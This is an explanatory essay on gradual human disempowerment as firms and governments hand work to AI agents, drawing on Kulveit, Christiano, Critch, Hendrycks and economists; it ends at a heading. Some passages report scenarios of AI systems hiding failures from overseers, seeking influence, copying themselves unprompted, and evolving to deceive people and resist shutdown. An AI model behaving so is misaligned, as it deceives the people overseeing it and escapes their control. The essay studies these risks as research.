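# Gradual human disempowerment through outsourcing to AI agents, and whether its speed decides if the outcome is existential

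## What is gradual disempowerment, and where did the idea come from?

Gradual disempowerment is a step-by-step loss of people's influence over their own future as they hand work and decisions to AI systems. It can happen without an AI takeover or malicious intent. The term dates from January 2025, though the worry is older. People who study AI risks disagree about how serious this one is.

A hypothetical furniture maker shows how the process might start. It replaces its eight-person timber-buying department with an AI agent, which compares suppliers around the clock and cuts the timber bill. The next year it gives the first rounds of hiring to another agent, because hundreds of people apply for each post and the agent can read every application. The purchasing and hiring agents now hold most of the information that a budget needs, so the firm has a third agent draw one up overnight. The firm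 has a good reason for each step, and no agent disobeys an instruction. The directors still vote on the budget every year, but they cannot follow all the reasoning behind it, and the staff who could have drafted a different one have left. The firm's rivals have made the same changes, so going back would leave it with higher costs than theirs.

Here, an AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction. Outsourcing to AI means giving an agent work or decisions that a person would otherwise handle. Human influence is people's practical ability to shape important outcomes and to change arrangements they dislike. The last part matters most for the furniture maker. Its directors got what they wanted, cheap timber and probably a sound budget, but they may have lost the means to get something else if they come to want it.

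One firm's trouble is small, since customers and investors can take their money to firms that people still run. The larger worry is that most companies, ministries and broadcasters will go through the same steps, leaving people without that option. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers tackling global problems, describes in its overview *Gradual disempowerment* how this could happen without anyone noticing. The first leaders to adopt AI feel no loss of power. They do well, and their competitors copy them. Later, a board tries to overrule its AI advisers, and the share price falls because the advisers had the better strategy.

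### Takeover, power grab and drift

The familiar picture of an AI catastrophe is a sudden takeover, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers never intended and is too capable to stop. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined people asking a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem, and the machine turning all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. He also described a small group deliberately seizing power by controlling the first superintelligence, choosing its goals and ruling the world by the group's own values.

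Gradual disempowerment differs from both because it can happen without anyone wanting it. A takeover requires an AI system with the wrong aims, and a power grab requires people with bad ones, but the furniture maker's story involves neither. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), who named the idea in their paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, attributed it to ordinary incentives: companies want profit, states want an edge over other states, and individuals want help and companionship. They concluded that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent the outcome. This is the main practical reason to treat it as a separate danger, since catching disobedient AI systems or conspirators would not stop it.

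In practice, the three can make one another more likely. A country that has automated its army and police has fewer officers who might refuse an order, which helps a would-be dictator as much as it helps an AI system with aims of its own.

### From "whimpers" to a named risk

Bostrom sorted the ways humanity could permanently lose its future into four kinds, and called the slow kind "whimpers". In a whimper, an advanced civilisation arises but drifts, gradually and irrevocably, to a point where the things people value have disappeared or survive only in traces. Competition drives this drift, because agents that spend resources on anything other than growth (Bostrom called them "hobbyists") fall behind those that spend everything on it. Evolution could run far faster among machine minds than among humans, because machine minds could copy themselves almost instantly.

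Bostrom distinguished two ways the hobbyists could fall behind. Their possessions might keep growing but make up a shrinking share of the total, or their possessions might shrink until the hobbyists die out. If property rights were enforced almost perfectly, only the first would happen. Kulveit and colleagues later made much the same distinction for humanity as a whole. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off but their share of influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure even their basic needs or freedoms.

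Bostrom's whimper played out among posthuman beings, partly on a cosmic scale, and he offered it as a suggestive narrative, not a proof. The AI researcher Paul Christiano moved the idea into present-day institutions. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) started from the fact that trial and error works well only on goals that people can measure. A police force can measure reported crime more easily than it can prevent crime. If it hands the job to powerful AI, complaints may fall because the system hides failures and discourages people from complaining. As the same thing happens across companies and legislatures, human reasoning has less and less influence on where society goes. Christiano expected real gains in wealth along the way, honest disagreement about whether anything was wrong, and perhaps no single moment at which people agreed that it was. He also expected that a state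 that tried to slow the process would fall behind economically and militarily. Only the first half of the post describes this slow decline. In the second half, some AI systems come to seek influence for themselves, and the story ends in a sudden breakdown much closer to a takeover.

A year later, Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, described how trade between companies run by AI could endanger people. Idealists set up autonomous corporations, which AI systems run without people, to make finance or manufacturing more efficient. Similar companies follow in mining, oil and forestry and supply the first group with raw materials. If some combination of these companies could sustain and expand an economy with no humans in it, people would lose their "trade leverage" because they would have nothing to offer that the companies needed.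 The resources this economy used up and the waste it released would then endanger people by default. No single person or institution would have decided to build it, so no one would have been in charge of making it safe. Critch and Krueger credited the idea to Alan Turing, who wrote about it in 1951. They were stricter than Bostrom about what counts as a disaster. They set aside futures in which people survive without flourishing, and regarded an economy made up mostly of machine trade as bleak but not yet a threat to human survival.

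In Christiano's account, people lose influence because powerful systems pursue the wrong targets on their behalf, whereas in Critch and Krueger's they lose it because nobody needs them any more. Kulveit and colleagues, six researchers at institutions including Charles University and the University of Toronto, combined the two accounts in January 2025 and extended them from the economy to culture and the state. They described this as generalising earlier work that had looked at these areas separately. They also cite a related idea, Atoosa Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" risk, in which small AI-induced harms build up until some shock brings collapse. In July 2025 Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) published a version in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

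By October 2026 the idea had reached mainstream news. CBS News published *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* (2026) on 19 October, and Landymore (2026) covered the idea for the technology site Futurism the next day in *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI*. Landymore's examples included students who give their homework to ChatGPT and a hiker stranded on a mountain after following an AI's plan. In these examples people think less for themselves, which Critch and Krueger listed separately as "human enfeeblement". Enfeeblement could make disempowerment worse, but people who still think for themselves also lose influence if no employer or government needs anything from them. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) was more careful, and noted that Kulveit and colleagues had described a scenario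 without giving a probability or timetable.

### The argument in six claims

Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" to mean how well a system does what people want, and they apply the word to markets and governments as well as software. Their argument consists of six claims, and a critic can dispute it at different points.

1. The economy, the state and culture are fairly well aligned with people today, but nothing guarantees that they will stay so. "Fairly" allows for wars, pollution and a good deal of injustice. A critic might answer that law, property and custom would hold the arrangement in place whatever happened to human work.
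2. Two things keep these systems aligned. People steer them openly, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and the systems also depend on human labour and thought. Kulveit and colleagues think that the dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. Someone who believes that votes and ownership do nearly all the work will reject this claim.
3. If the systems come to rely less on human labour and thought, people become less able to steer them by either route. The obvious reply is that people could live off shares or public payments, go on voting, and keep their influence without earning a wage.
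4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did. A media company that profits from addictive content can use AI to make it more addictive. The reply here is that AI systems might warn their owners, or that regulators might step in.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. Wealth buys favourable regulation, for instance, and the regulation brings more wealth. Against this, a critic can point to checks and balances, since states regulate markets and public opinion restrains states.
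6. If all these systems drift away from people together, people end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to feed themselves. Kulveit and colleagues call that an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Critics can doubt that the loss would be permanent, perhaps because advanced AI would itself help people to recover. They can also doubt that it would be a catastrophe: 80,000 Hours notes that some versions might look like a utopia under benevolent AI management.

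The argument depends on the third claim. The fourth and fifth make matters worse, but the argument doesn't need either, because Kulveit and colleagues also describe how the economy, culture and the state could each go wrong independently. The third claim is conditional, so the argument also needs the premise that firms and governments will in fact replace people with AI. The paper supports that premise separately with an argument from competitive pressure.

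The evidence is also stronger for some claims than for others. For the second claim, Kulveit and colleagues cite figures from the United States, where pay for labour has made up around 60% of national output for over a century and consumer spending makes up around 70%. These figures show that the economy depends on people as workers and customers. It is plausible that the economy serves people because of this dependence, but that is an inference. The last four claims are about a situation that has never existed.

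### Extent, rate, control and reversibility

People often conflate four things when they argue about gradual disempowerment. The extent of the transfer is how much work and decision-making has passed to AI agents in total, however long that took. The rate is how much passes to them per year. Control is what people can still do about the agents. It is effective if people can understand, change or stop what the agents do, and nominal if people keep a formal right to decide that no longer changes what happens. Reversibility is whether people could take the work back, and what they would have to give up to do so.

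Suppose the furniture maker spent six years outsourcing its three departments, and a competitor outsourced the same three in six months but kept a small team. That team still buys a tenth of the timber and drafts its own budget every spring to compare with the agent's. Because of that timber, the competitor has outsourced slightly less than the furniture maker. It moved more than ten times as fast, yet it has more effective control and could reverse the outsourcing more easily. This shows only that rate, extent, control and reversibility don't have to change together. Firms in a hurry may well be the least likely to pay for a spare team, in which case faster outsourcing would tend to come with poorer control.

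People confuse the four partly because they change together in the best-known scenarios. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, Christiano imagined humans delegating their work to 100 billion AI "employees". He argued that by then people have no other option, the AI systems are powerful enough to stop them, and the change eventually becomes impossible to undo. In this scenario, delegation becomes irreversible because it is so extensive. At a smaller scale, extent and reversibility are much less closely linked. A firm that outsources all its translation can reverse the decision next month, so long as human translators are still looking for work.

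Kulveit and colleagues use "gradual" to contrast this process with an abrupt takeover, not to suggest that it will take a long time. The word can mislead because it sounds like a description of speed, and people may assume that a slow process can be stopped. They quote a 2024 forecast by Andrew Critch, who put the chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI and dies out as a result at 50%, with most of that probability falling between 2030 and 2040. Bostrom had already separated speed from reversibility in 2002. He wrote that a "whimper" might take a long time to play out, but that choices in the near term could settle whether it happened, because the process might be impossible to halt once it had begun.

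Nominal and effective control look the same from outside until somebody tests them. Christiano gave the example of military leaders who issue an order to a largely automated force and find that it has no effect. Similarly, the furniture maker's directors will not know whether their control is effective until they vote against the budget.

Extent is by far the easiest of the four to measure, so people often use it as a proxy for the other three. Kulveit and colleagues propose several measures of extent, such as labour's share of national output, AI's share of it, and the proportion of widely consumed content that AI creates. Some of their other measures come closer to measuring control, including how much money AI systems spend without supervision and how well democratic procedures still influence outcomes. They offer no measure of reversibility, and they list as an open research question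 where the tipping points are beyond which human influence is critically compromised.

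## Why would firms hand over decisions if nobody wants to lose control?

Firms would hand over decisions because each handover saves money or time and gives up little control. For example, a manager who lets an AI agent buy timber is deciding how to buy timber, without considering how the choice affects human influence in the long run.

### Four incentives

Kulveit and colleagues expect four incentives to push firms towards AI. The most familiar is competitive pressure. If AI systems make better and faster decisions about investment and supplies, a company that keeps strict human oversight will fall behind one that doesn't. This pushes firms to hand over authority as well as jobs, because an agent that needs a person to approve every order can work only as fast as that person.

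AI labour is also easy to copy. A good timber buyer needs years of training, and a firm that wants fifty has to find each one. Once one agent can do the job, the firm can run fifty copies day and night for the price of computing, and update them all at once. Investors therefore have a reason to prefer companies that can grow this way.

Firms face more regulation when they employ people than when they use AI. Employers must follow minimum wage and workplace safety rules and pay social security contributions, none of which apply to an AI agent. This difference in labour costs doesn't depend on AI being unregulated. The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024, so Kulveit and colleagues were overstating the case when they wrote of a "regulatory vacuum" around AI in January 2025.

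The remaining incentive can take effect before the agents are any good. If a firm expects agents to handle its contracts in five years, it has little reason to train a junior lawyer now, and students have less reason to study law. Five years later there are fewer lawyers, so the firm may turn to agents even if they are worse than it had hoped. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, add that people learn to judge work by first doing its routine parts. Automating junior jobs therefore reduces the number of people who will later be able to check the agents, a problem they call the "Missing Junior Loop". A shortage of lawyers should raise their pay and attract students again, but the shortage would last until those students are trained.

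### From tasks to goals

Firms usually start by outsourcing tasks. An agent might compare timber prices while a person places the order. Later the agent places the order and a person approves it, and eventually the agent buys whatever it calculates the firm will need. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes the same progression in advertising. A company's AI spends a year producing adverts from detailed human descriptions, and the company then finds it more efficient just to ask for a new campaign based on past successes. An agent with such an open-ended instruction may need access to bank accounts, control over other agents, and the power to hire and fire.

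The choice of goals is the last thing firms hand over, and the hardest handover to notice. Directors who tell an agent to "raise profits" have formally set the goal, but the agent decides which markets to enter and how much quality to give up for a lower price. If the board then picks one of three options from a strategy paper the agent wrote, the agent has also chosen which goals the board considers.

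Hendrycks expects managers to check the agents' work carefully at first and to stop after months without a correction. They would have some reason to stop, because a clean record is evidence of reliability, but it is weak evidence about rare mistakes. A buying agent that makes a serious error once in every 400 orders, on average, has about a 5% chance of placing 1,200 orders without one.

Cost also pushes managers to hand over decisions. Catalini and colleagues argue that computing and accumulated data keep making it cheaper to automate a task, while human time limits how cheap it can become to check the result. They note that the first popular AI products produced things a person could check in seconds, such as chat replies, images and short pieces of code. A person might need days to check a long project, so checking makes up more of the total cost as agents take on longer work.

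### What approval costs

In an illustrative example, two firms each sell 1,000 units a month at $100 and spend $60,000 on production. The cautious firm spends another $30,000 on people who approve its agents' decisions, while the lean firm spends $5,000.

| | Cautious firm | Lean firm |
|---|---|---|
| Production | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Human approval | $30,000 | $5,000 |
| Monthly profit at $100 a unit | $10,000 | $35,000 |
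| Monthly profit at $80 a unit | −$10,000 | $15,000 |

The cautious firm needs $90 a unit to break even and the lean firm needs $65, so at $100 both make money, and the cautious firm could carry on for years. Then the lean firm cuts its price to $80. If the cautious firm keeps its old price, it loses its customers. If it matches the cut and both firms still sell 1,000 units a month, it loses $10,000 a month while the lean firm earns $15,000. The lean firm can outlast its rival at any price between $65 and $90.

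The price cut also costs the lean firm $20,000 a month, so it makes sense only if the lean firm expects to win customers or see its rival close. Without a price war, the lean firm would still have $25,000 a month more than the cautious firm to spend on growth. Even if the cautious firm's directors never change their minds about oversight, they can cut the approval budget or go out of business, and either way less human approval is left in the market.

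The cautious firm's extra approval pays for itself if it prevents agent errors that would cost more than $25,000 a month on average, the equivalent of one $1.5 million error every five years. But a firm losing $10,000 a month may close before its rival makes a big mistake. Caution also helps the firm compete only if its rival bears the cost of its own mistakes, and Catalini and colleagues worry that firms will keep the savings from unchecked agents while other people bear much of the risk. They also see a commercial opportunity for firms that can check their agents' results well enough to insure them, because careless rivals can't offer the same guarantee.

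Buyers could also save the cautious firm by paying for human judgment. It needs them to pay $90 when the lean firm charges $80, and $105 if it is to earn as much as the lean firm does. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich point to a similar case in aviation. Airlines competed hard and flying still became much safer, because passengers cared about safety, regulators set standards, and accidents and attacks could ruin an airline. Legal settlements over the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. But airline passengers were protecting their own lives, whereas someone buying a chair gains nothing obvious from knowing that a person approved the timber order. Aviation is therefore a good reason to expect firms to keep the checks that prevent disasters, but a much weaker reason to expect them to pay for checks that only preserve people's ability to change course.

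A rule that binds both firms would work as well. If each had to spend $30,000 on approval, the lean firm would also lose $10,000 a month at a price of $80, so it would have no reason to cut its price that low. The rule would not bind a lean competitor abroad. A voluntary pact would be even weaker, because each firm would gain by breaking it.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show why firms might keep replacing workers even if they all foresaw the harm. In the model, N identical firms each choose what share of their workers' tasks to automate. Each automated task saves the firm an amount s. The worker who loses the job then buys less, which costs the industry ℓ in sales, but the firm that automated the task loses only ℓ/N. Automation gets harder as a firm does more of it, at a rate k. Each firm therefore automates a share (s − ℓ/N)/k of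 its tasks, although all of them would earn more if they all stopped at (s − ℓ)/k.

In an example from Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, automating a task that costs $100 in wages saves the firm $70 and removes $35 from the industry's sales. If the industry has ten firms, the one that automates loses only $3.50 of its own sales. With very many firms, the same example has them automating twice as much as would be best for their combined profits. More competition makes the problem worse, and a monopolist would not have it. Each firm does best by automating this much whatever its rivals do, so promises to hold back don't last.

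The harm in this model is lost customers, and no firm loses control. The same logic applies to oversight only if a firm that cuts it also harms other firms, for instance by leaving the industry short of people who know how to check an agent's work. That seems plausible, but it doesn't follow from the model.

### Companies that trade mainly with each other

In these examples the firms still compete for human customers. In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) describe how that could change through a "production web", a group of automated companies that supply everything the others need. Their fictional story begins with software that helps managers run a company. Managers find it can do almost all of their work. Another product then automates engineering, including improvements to the management software.

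The more automated companies can close deals in seconds instead of days, so they prefer to deal with one another. Eventually, automated companies in materials, construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing can operate with no input from anyone outside the group. Ordinary managers bring this about by buying useful software, whereas Critch and Krueger's earlier version of the scenario began with idealists.

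For years people benefit from cheap goods, and many who lose their jobs receive generous severance pay. Even worried board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or only keeping them content. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the companies for basic needs and can't stop them. The companies then use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

The story is least convincing about why the companies' owners would lose out. A company's profits normally go to people, who spend them on things that people want, so even a fully automated steelmaker ultimately serves human customers. Critch and Russell address this by giving the companies a mixture of goals, namely profit, size, market share and status, which the software learned by imitating human executives. Two companies that pursue size can go on selling steel and machinery to each other without benefiting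 people. The story therefore works only if the owners cannot reset those goals, or don't try until it is too late. Speed explains why automated companies would trade with each other, but not why their owners would lose their claim on the profits.

Critch and Russell compare the production web to the oil industry, which people built and now find very hard to shut down or even regulate. The comparison supports the idea that an industry can become hard to stop, but not that it can do without people, since oil companies have plenty of human customers and shareholders who want them to continue.

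### Do the agents have to be selfish?

Hendrycks reaches a similar fear by applying evolutionary theory to AI. Natural selection operates wherever individuals vary, later generations resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI agents meet all three conditions, because firms adapt them to different jobs, build new versions from old ones, and copy whatever works. If one company tells its agent never to break the law and another tells its agent not to get caught, the second agent has more ways to make money, so Hendrycks expects agents with such loose limits to do better and spread. After many generations, which could take minutes for machines, he expects the most influential agents to be deceptive and power-seeking.

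Hendrycks calls such agents "selfish", a word he uses to describe their behaviour, not their motives. A lion that kills another male's cubs spreads its own genes without intending to. Similarly, he says, an AI agent that takes over a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly, whether or not it has intentions.

Boudry and Friederich reply that dog breeding meets the same three conditions and has produced obedient dogs. They argue that the outcome depends on who controls reproduction, and people still choose which AI systems to build, sell and scrap. They don't conclude that AI is safe, because breeders have also produced fighting dogs and an army might want lethal agents. They agree with Hendrycks about what would happen if AI systems began copying themselves without supervision and competing for resources, which they call "going feral". *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*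 (2026) makes the related argument that developers select AI for usefulness, so it is more likely to develop a habit of flattering users than a wish to dominate them.

In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry answered a new paper by three scientists who think evolving AI is a serious threat. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) wrote in *Reply to Boudry* that breeding can go wrong even while people control it, because breeders can judge a complex AI system only by how it behaves in tests, and tests can miss rare, catastrophic failures. They also cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions.

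This disagreement is about whether agents will come to resist people, and firms could hand over their decisions either way. If both firms in the worked example used perfectly obedient agents, the lean firm would still win, because competition there selects among firms and favours those that spend least on human approval. Hendrycks needs selfish agents for his claim that AI systems will deceive people and resist being switched off, but not for his claim that competition moves decisions away from people. Counting job losses as "selfish" makes the two claims look more alike than they are. If Boudry and Friederich are right about domestication, the pressure to delegate may even be stronger, because managers will trust a docile, helpful agent with more decisions.

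### Where outsourcing might stop

One good economic reason to doubt that firms would outsource everything is that automation has usually created new work for people, which the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call the "reinstatement effect". With AI agents, somebody has to set them up, manage them and check their work. But Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite research by David Autor and colleagues, who found that displacement has intensified over the past four decades and that new work has not always kept pace. New work also protects workers only until agents can do it. Kulveit and colleagues write that a calculator left people to work out when arithmetic was useful, whereas AI can increasingly do that too.

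In *AI & Jobs*, Leicht expects the two patterns to follow one another. At first AI would affect jobs as earlier technology did, with some people losing jobs and others finding new ones. Perhaps five years later, agents could run whole companies in so many fields that displaced workers would have no other work to move into.

People might also stay essential for a few tasks that the rest of the economy depends on. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, calls work a "bottleneck" if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it. His examples include producing food and energy, logistics, and decision-making. People can expect good pay for bottleneck work as long as it needs them. However, Restrepo assumes that AI will eventually be able to do any job given enough computing power, and that computing power will keep growing. On those assumptions, the economy automates every bottleneck. Any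 work it leaves entirely to people is "supplementary", meaning that growth can continue without more of it. His examples include crafts, hospitality and the work of judges. People would still have jobs, but the economy wouldn't rely on them for its most important decisions.

Physical work could take longer to automate. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) estimates that language-based reasoning needs 10¹¹ to 10¹³ operations per second, while tasks such as handling objects need 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸. If computing power stayed scarce enough, people could keep doing the physical bottleneck tasks for a very long time. In *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) also expect a slow transition. They cite an estimate that people will remain cheaper than automation for decades in many visual tasks that computers can already do, even if the cost of automation halves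 every year.

Their evidence on reasoning is out of date. They pointed out that the best AI score on ARC-AGI-2, a test of applying unfamiliar rules, was only 16%, but AI systems have since scored far higher. If AI can reason cheaply well before it can do physical work cheaply, firms will outsource decisions first. The furniture maker would still employ people to unload the timber, but they would have no say in which timber it bought.

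Finally, customers may prefer people. Thompson and colleagues give the example of sport, which depends on human struggle and achievement. Restrepo doubts that this preference reaches very far, and asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a better AI diagnosis because it lacked "the human touch". Some demand for human service will surely survive, but it protects the jobs in which customers can see the person, and companies make most of their important decisions out of customers' sight.

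### Some work, but not a living wage

Comparative advantage is the most general reason to expect people to keep working. People can be worth employing even if AI is better at everything, because computing power spent on one job is unavailable for another. Suppose an agent can draft 100 contracts or check 10 insurance claims in an hour, while a person can manage one of either. The agent could draft ten contracts in the time it takes to check one claim, so an employer with limited computing power does better to have the person check claims and keep the agent on contracts.

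The same numbers limit the person's pay. The agent could do the person's hour of work in six minutes, so if an hour of the agent's time costs $50, the employer will pay the person no more than $5 an hour. If the agent's price falls to $10, the limit falls to $1. The person is certain to have a job at all only if computing power stays scarce and hiring and managing someone costs the employer little.

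Restrepo is more hopeful about pay. In his model, the value of computing power eventually settles at a fixed level, and average wages settle above their level before AI could do every job. Labour's share of national income still falls towards zero, because computing power keeps growing and the contribution of human work doesn't. His condition for the higher wages is that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Land and energy are scarce too, and Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI companies could outbid people for them and make necessities unaffordable. Leicht expects agents to keep getting cheaper and thinks wages could fall below what people need to live on. Comparative advantage is compatible with either outcome, depending on what agents cost compared with food and housing.

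Good wages would not bring workers much influence either. Restrepo assumes that workers receive the full value of what they add, but Thompson and colleagues warn that the owners of AI companies could gain overwhelming political power and change how income is shared. Workers would have little bargaining power. If the person checking insurance claims goes on strike, the employer can replace each hour of lost work with six minutes of an agent's time, which costs $5.

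## How could losing economic usefulness mean losing influence?

Once AI can check insurance claims, the person who checks them can no longer put much pressure on an employer by going on strike, but can still vote. How much this loss matters depends on why companies and governments serve people. Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons. The first is explicit influence, which people have when they steer institutions on purpose, for instance by voting, boycotting a company or donating to a cause. The second is implicit influence, which people have because institutions need their work, taxes, spending and obedience, and get less of these from people who are sick, untrained or angry.

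Implicit influence works without anyone intending it. An office worker can buy a coffee made from beans grown by a farmer who has never met her and has no particular wish to help her. The coffee is there because customers can pay for it, and most can pay because somebody wants the work they do.

The two kinds of influence overlap. A strike is a deliberate act, but it works only if the employer needs the strikers, and a boycott works only if the company needs the boycotters' money. Even an election changes a government only if officials, judges and soldiers act on the result. So if institutions stopped needing people, people could lose some of their explicit influence too, even if they kept all their legal rights.

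### Wages and customers

In the US, about 60% of output goes to pay and about 70% to consumer spending. The two are connected because most people's spending money comes from their pay. The share that goes to pay can shrink. According to Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the jobs website Indeed, workers received 54.1% of the output of American businesses outside farming in the first quarter of 2026, the lowest share on record and down from 65% in the early 1950s. This measure covers only part of the economy, so it can't be compared directly with the 60%, and much of the fall came before AI agents existed.

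A simplified example shows what a much larger fall would do. Suppose an economy produces $100 of goods a year. Workers receive $60, pay a tenth of it in tax and spend the rest. Owners of companies, land and machines receive $40, pay 5% in tax, spend 40% and invest what remains. AI agents then triple output while total wages stay the same.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | $100 | $300 |
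| Workers' wages | $60 | $60 |
| Owners' income | $40 | $240 |
| Workers' spending | $54 | $54 |
| Owners' spending | $16 | $96 |
| Tax from workers | $6 | $6 |
| Tax from owners | $2 | $12 |

If prices haven't changed, workers can still buy what they bought before. But their share of consumer spending has fallen from 77% to 36%, so companies have less reason to design products for them. Consumer spending has also fallen from 70% of output to 50%, and more of the economy is devoted to building things like data centres. This is the mildest form of relative disempowerment, and many people would happily accept it in return for steady wages and better technology.

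Many workers also own shares or a house, and whether owning capital could replace wages as a source of power is a separate question. But ownership is much less evenly spread than the ability to work. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) points out that people can accumulate capital but not brains, and that ownership of AI services is even more concentrated than ownership of capital in general. Unless governments step in, a shift from wages to profits therefore moves spending power towards fewer people.

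If wages fell as well, the loss could become absolute. Kulveit and colleagues expect that companies might then stop making goods that use a lot of land or energy for people who can't pay much. Prices for such goods would rise first, and some people might be unable to afford rent even as things made mostly by thinking, such as personalised films, became cheap.

### What governments need from citizens

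In the same example, the government's revenue rises from $8 to $18, but the share that comes from wages falls from 75% to 33%, so the government depends less on its workers. It may not feel richer, because its revenue has fallen from 8% of output to 6%, and salaries and pensions tend to rise with the rest of the economy. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) uses a more detailed model and finds that a falling labour share worsens the deficit because governments tax labour more heavily than capital. In the model's baseline, wages rise even as their share of income falls, so a government could become less dependent on workers while workers felt they were doing well.

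Kulveit and colleagues worry that people could lose influence over governments that no longer need them economically. They draw on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that rulers became more responsive when they needed people's labour, taxes and military service. A government that wants skilled workers has to build schools, and one that wants a motivated army has a reason to give soldiers political rights. Kulveit and colleagues say that authoritarian governments in South Korea and Taiwan had to invest in education and the rule of law, which helped turn both countries into democracies about two generations later.

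Governments also need people to carry out their decisions. Most taxpayers pay voluntarily, and a government that lost their cooperation would struggle to collect much. Officials use their own judgement when they apply rules to particular families or businesses. The police and the army matter most, because even a dictator needs people to staff them. Soldiers may overthrow a government that mistreats the communities they come from, or stand aside while others do, and an individual soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd. Automated forces would remove both of these limits on a government's power, and AI surveillance could help it stop protests before they began.

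Ignoring citizens therefore does a government less harm. Today, a government that closes universities will later be short of engineers and tax revenue, and one that jails protesters risks strikes and mutiny. If AI agents did the engineering and policing, it could do either with much less damage to itself. Voters could still remove it if it continued to hold fair elections.

### How AI could change what people want

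Votes and purchases express what people want, so AI could also weaken human influence by shaping those wants. Kulveit and colleagues compare ideas to living things that compete to spread. Until now ideas have needed human hosts, which limited the damage they could do. When a community adopted a ruinous belief, it tended to fail, and the belief usually disappeared with it. AI systems that write, recommend and read could keep such a belief going even if the community that held it failed.

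A piece of culture can survive partly because AI models can easily reproduce it. A small example began in early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing Chat started to call itself "Sydney" and behave in a moody, sometimes hostile way. Users shared the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Llama 3.1, a model from a different company, then took on the same character after a few lines of prompting, though little harm came of it.

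The argument is harder to pin down for culture than for wages or taxes. Culture has always shaped what people want, as Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge, so it is difficult to say when a change of mind is a loss of influence. People can also turn away from AI content they come to see as bad for them. The risk is greatest when they don't notice the content's effect, for example if a patient and affectionate AI companion slowly changes someone's politics.

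### Shifted burdens

The state could make up for falling wages by paying people itself, but they would then depend more on the state just as it came to depend less on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this a shifted burden. Suppose one of the furniture maker's former timber buyers used to earn $4,000 a month and now receives $4,000 a month from the government. She shops as before, so the economy still serves her as a customer. But the government used to collect tax from her and now pays her, so it would save money if she died or emigrated. It can also put pressure on her by stopping the payment, and she has no work to withhold in return.

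Other remedies have the same weakness. If the state regulates AI media to protect people from manipulation, it gains power over what voters read. If voters get more direct control of the state to stop it from abusing that power, whoever can sway public opinion has more to gain by doing so. The remedies still help. The timber buyer is far better off with the payment than without it, and in a working democracy she and millions of other recipients could vote out a government that cut it. *How to Count AIs* (2026) suggests that governments could share the gains through tax credits or a universal basic income, and similarly notes that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

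Kulveit and colleagues reply that trouble in one part of society tends to spread to the others, which they call mutual reinforcement. For decades the tobacco industry used its money to influence the law and public attitudes to smoking, and companies that profit from replacing people with AI could do the same. But influence can also run from culture to the economy, as when campaigners change what customers will accept. So the connections between the economy, the state and culture are not by themselves a reason to expect decline.

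The argument that people will lose influence depends on how strong the incentives are for companies, governments and individuals to give AI a larger role. Mutual reinforcement would worsen the effects of strong incentives, but it could just as easily help people recover their influence if the incentives are weak.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, made the most detailed case that governments would stop caring about people they didn't need, comparing AI to oil. A "rentier state" lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil instead of taxes on its people's work. Many of these states have done worse for ordinary citizens than countries with more varied economies, a pattern known as the resource curse. Drago and Laine think this happens because a ruler with an oilfield has little to gain from better schools. If AI does most of the work, they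 argue, governments and companies everywhere will have just as little to gain from investing in people. Parents may still want human teachers, but the state will no longer earn anything back by paying for them.

Drago and Laine expect the curse to be stronger with AI than with oil. Oil states still need people to run ministries and armies, and they have a reason to develop other industries because the oil may run out. To spot the curse early, Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes provided 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, and Saudi Arabia about 75%. If rich countries came to rely on taxes from AI companies to a similar degree, they would take it as a sign that the curse had begun.

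Drago and Laine give incentives as only one of three reasons why states have come to treat people better over the past few centuries. The others are the moral ideas of the Enlightenment and the wealth and technology that made it affordable to help the poor. AI would probably add to the wealth, and its effect on moral ideas is unclear. The argument therefore depends on incentives mattering more than ideas in the long run. To support this, Drago and Laine cite research on ancient warfare. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could fight with it, and that elite held power. Iron allowed a large part of the population to be armed, after which power spread more widely and economic inequality fell. The example fits their theory, but it concerns people's usefulness as fighters rather than as workers.

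### The evidence from oil states

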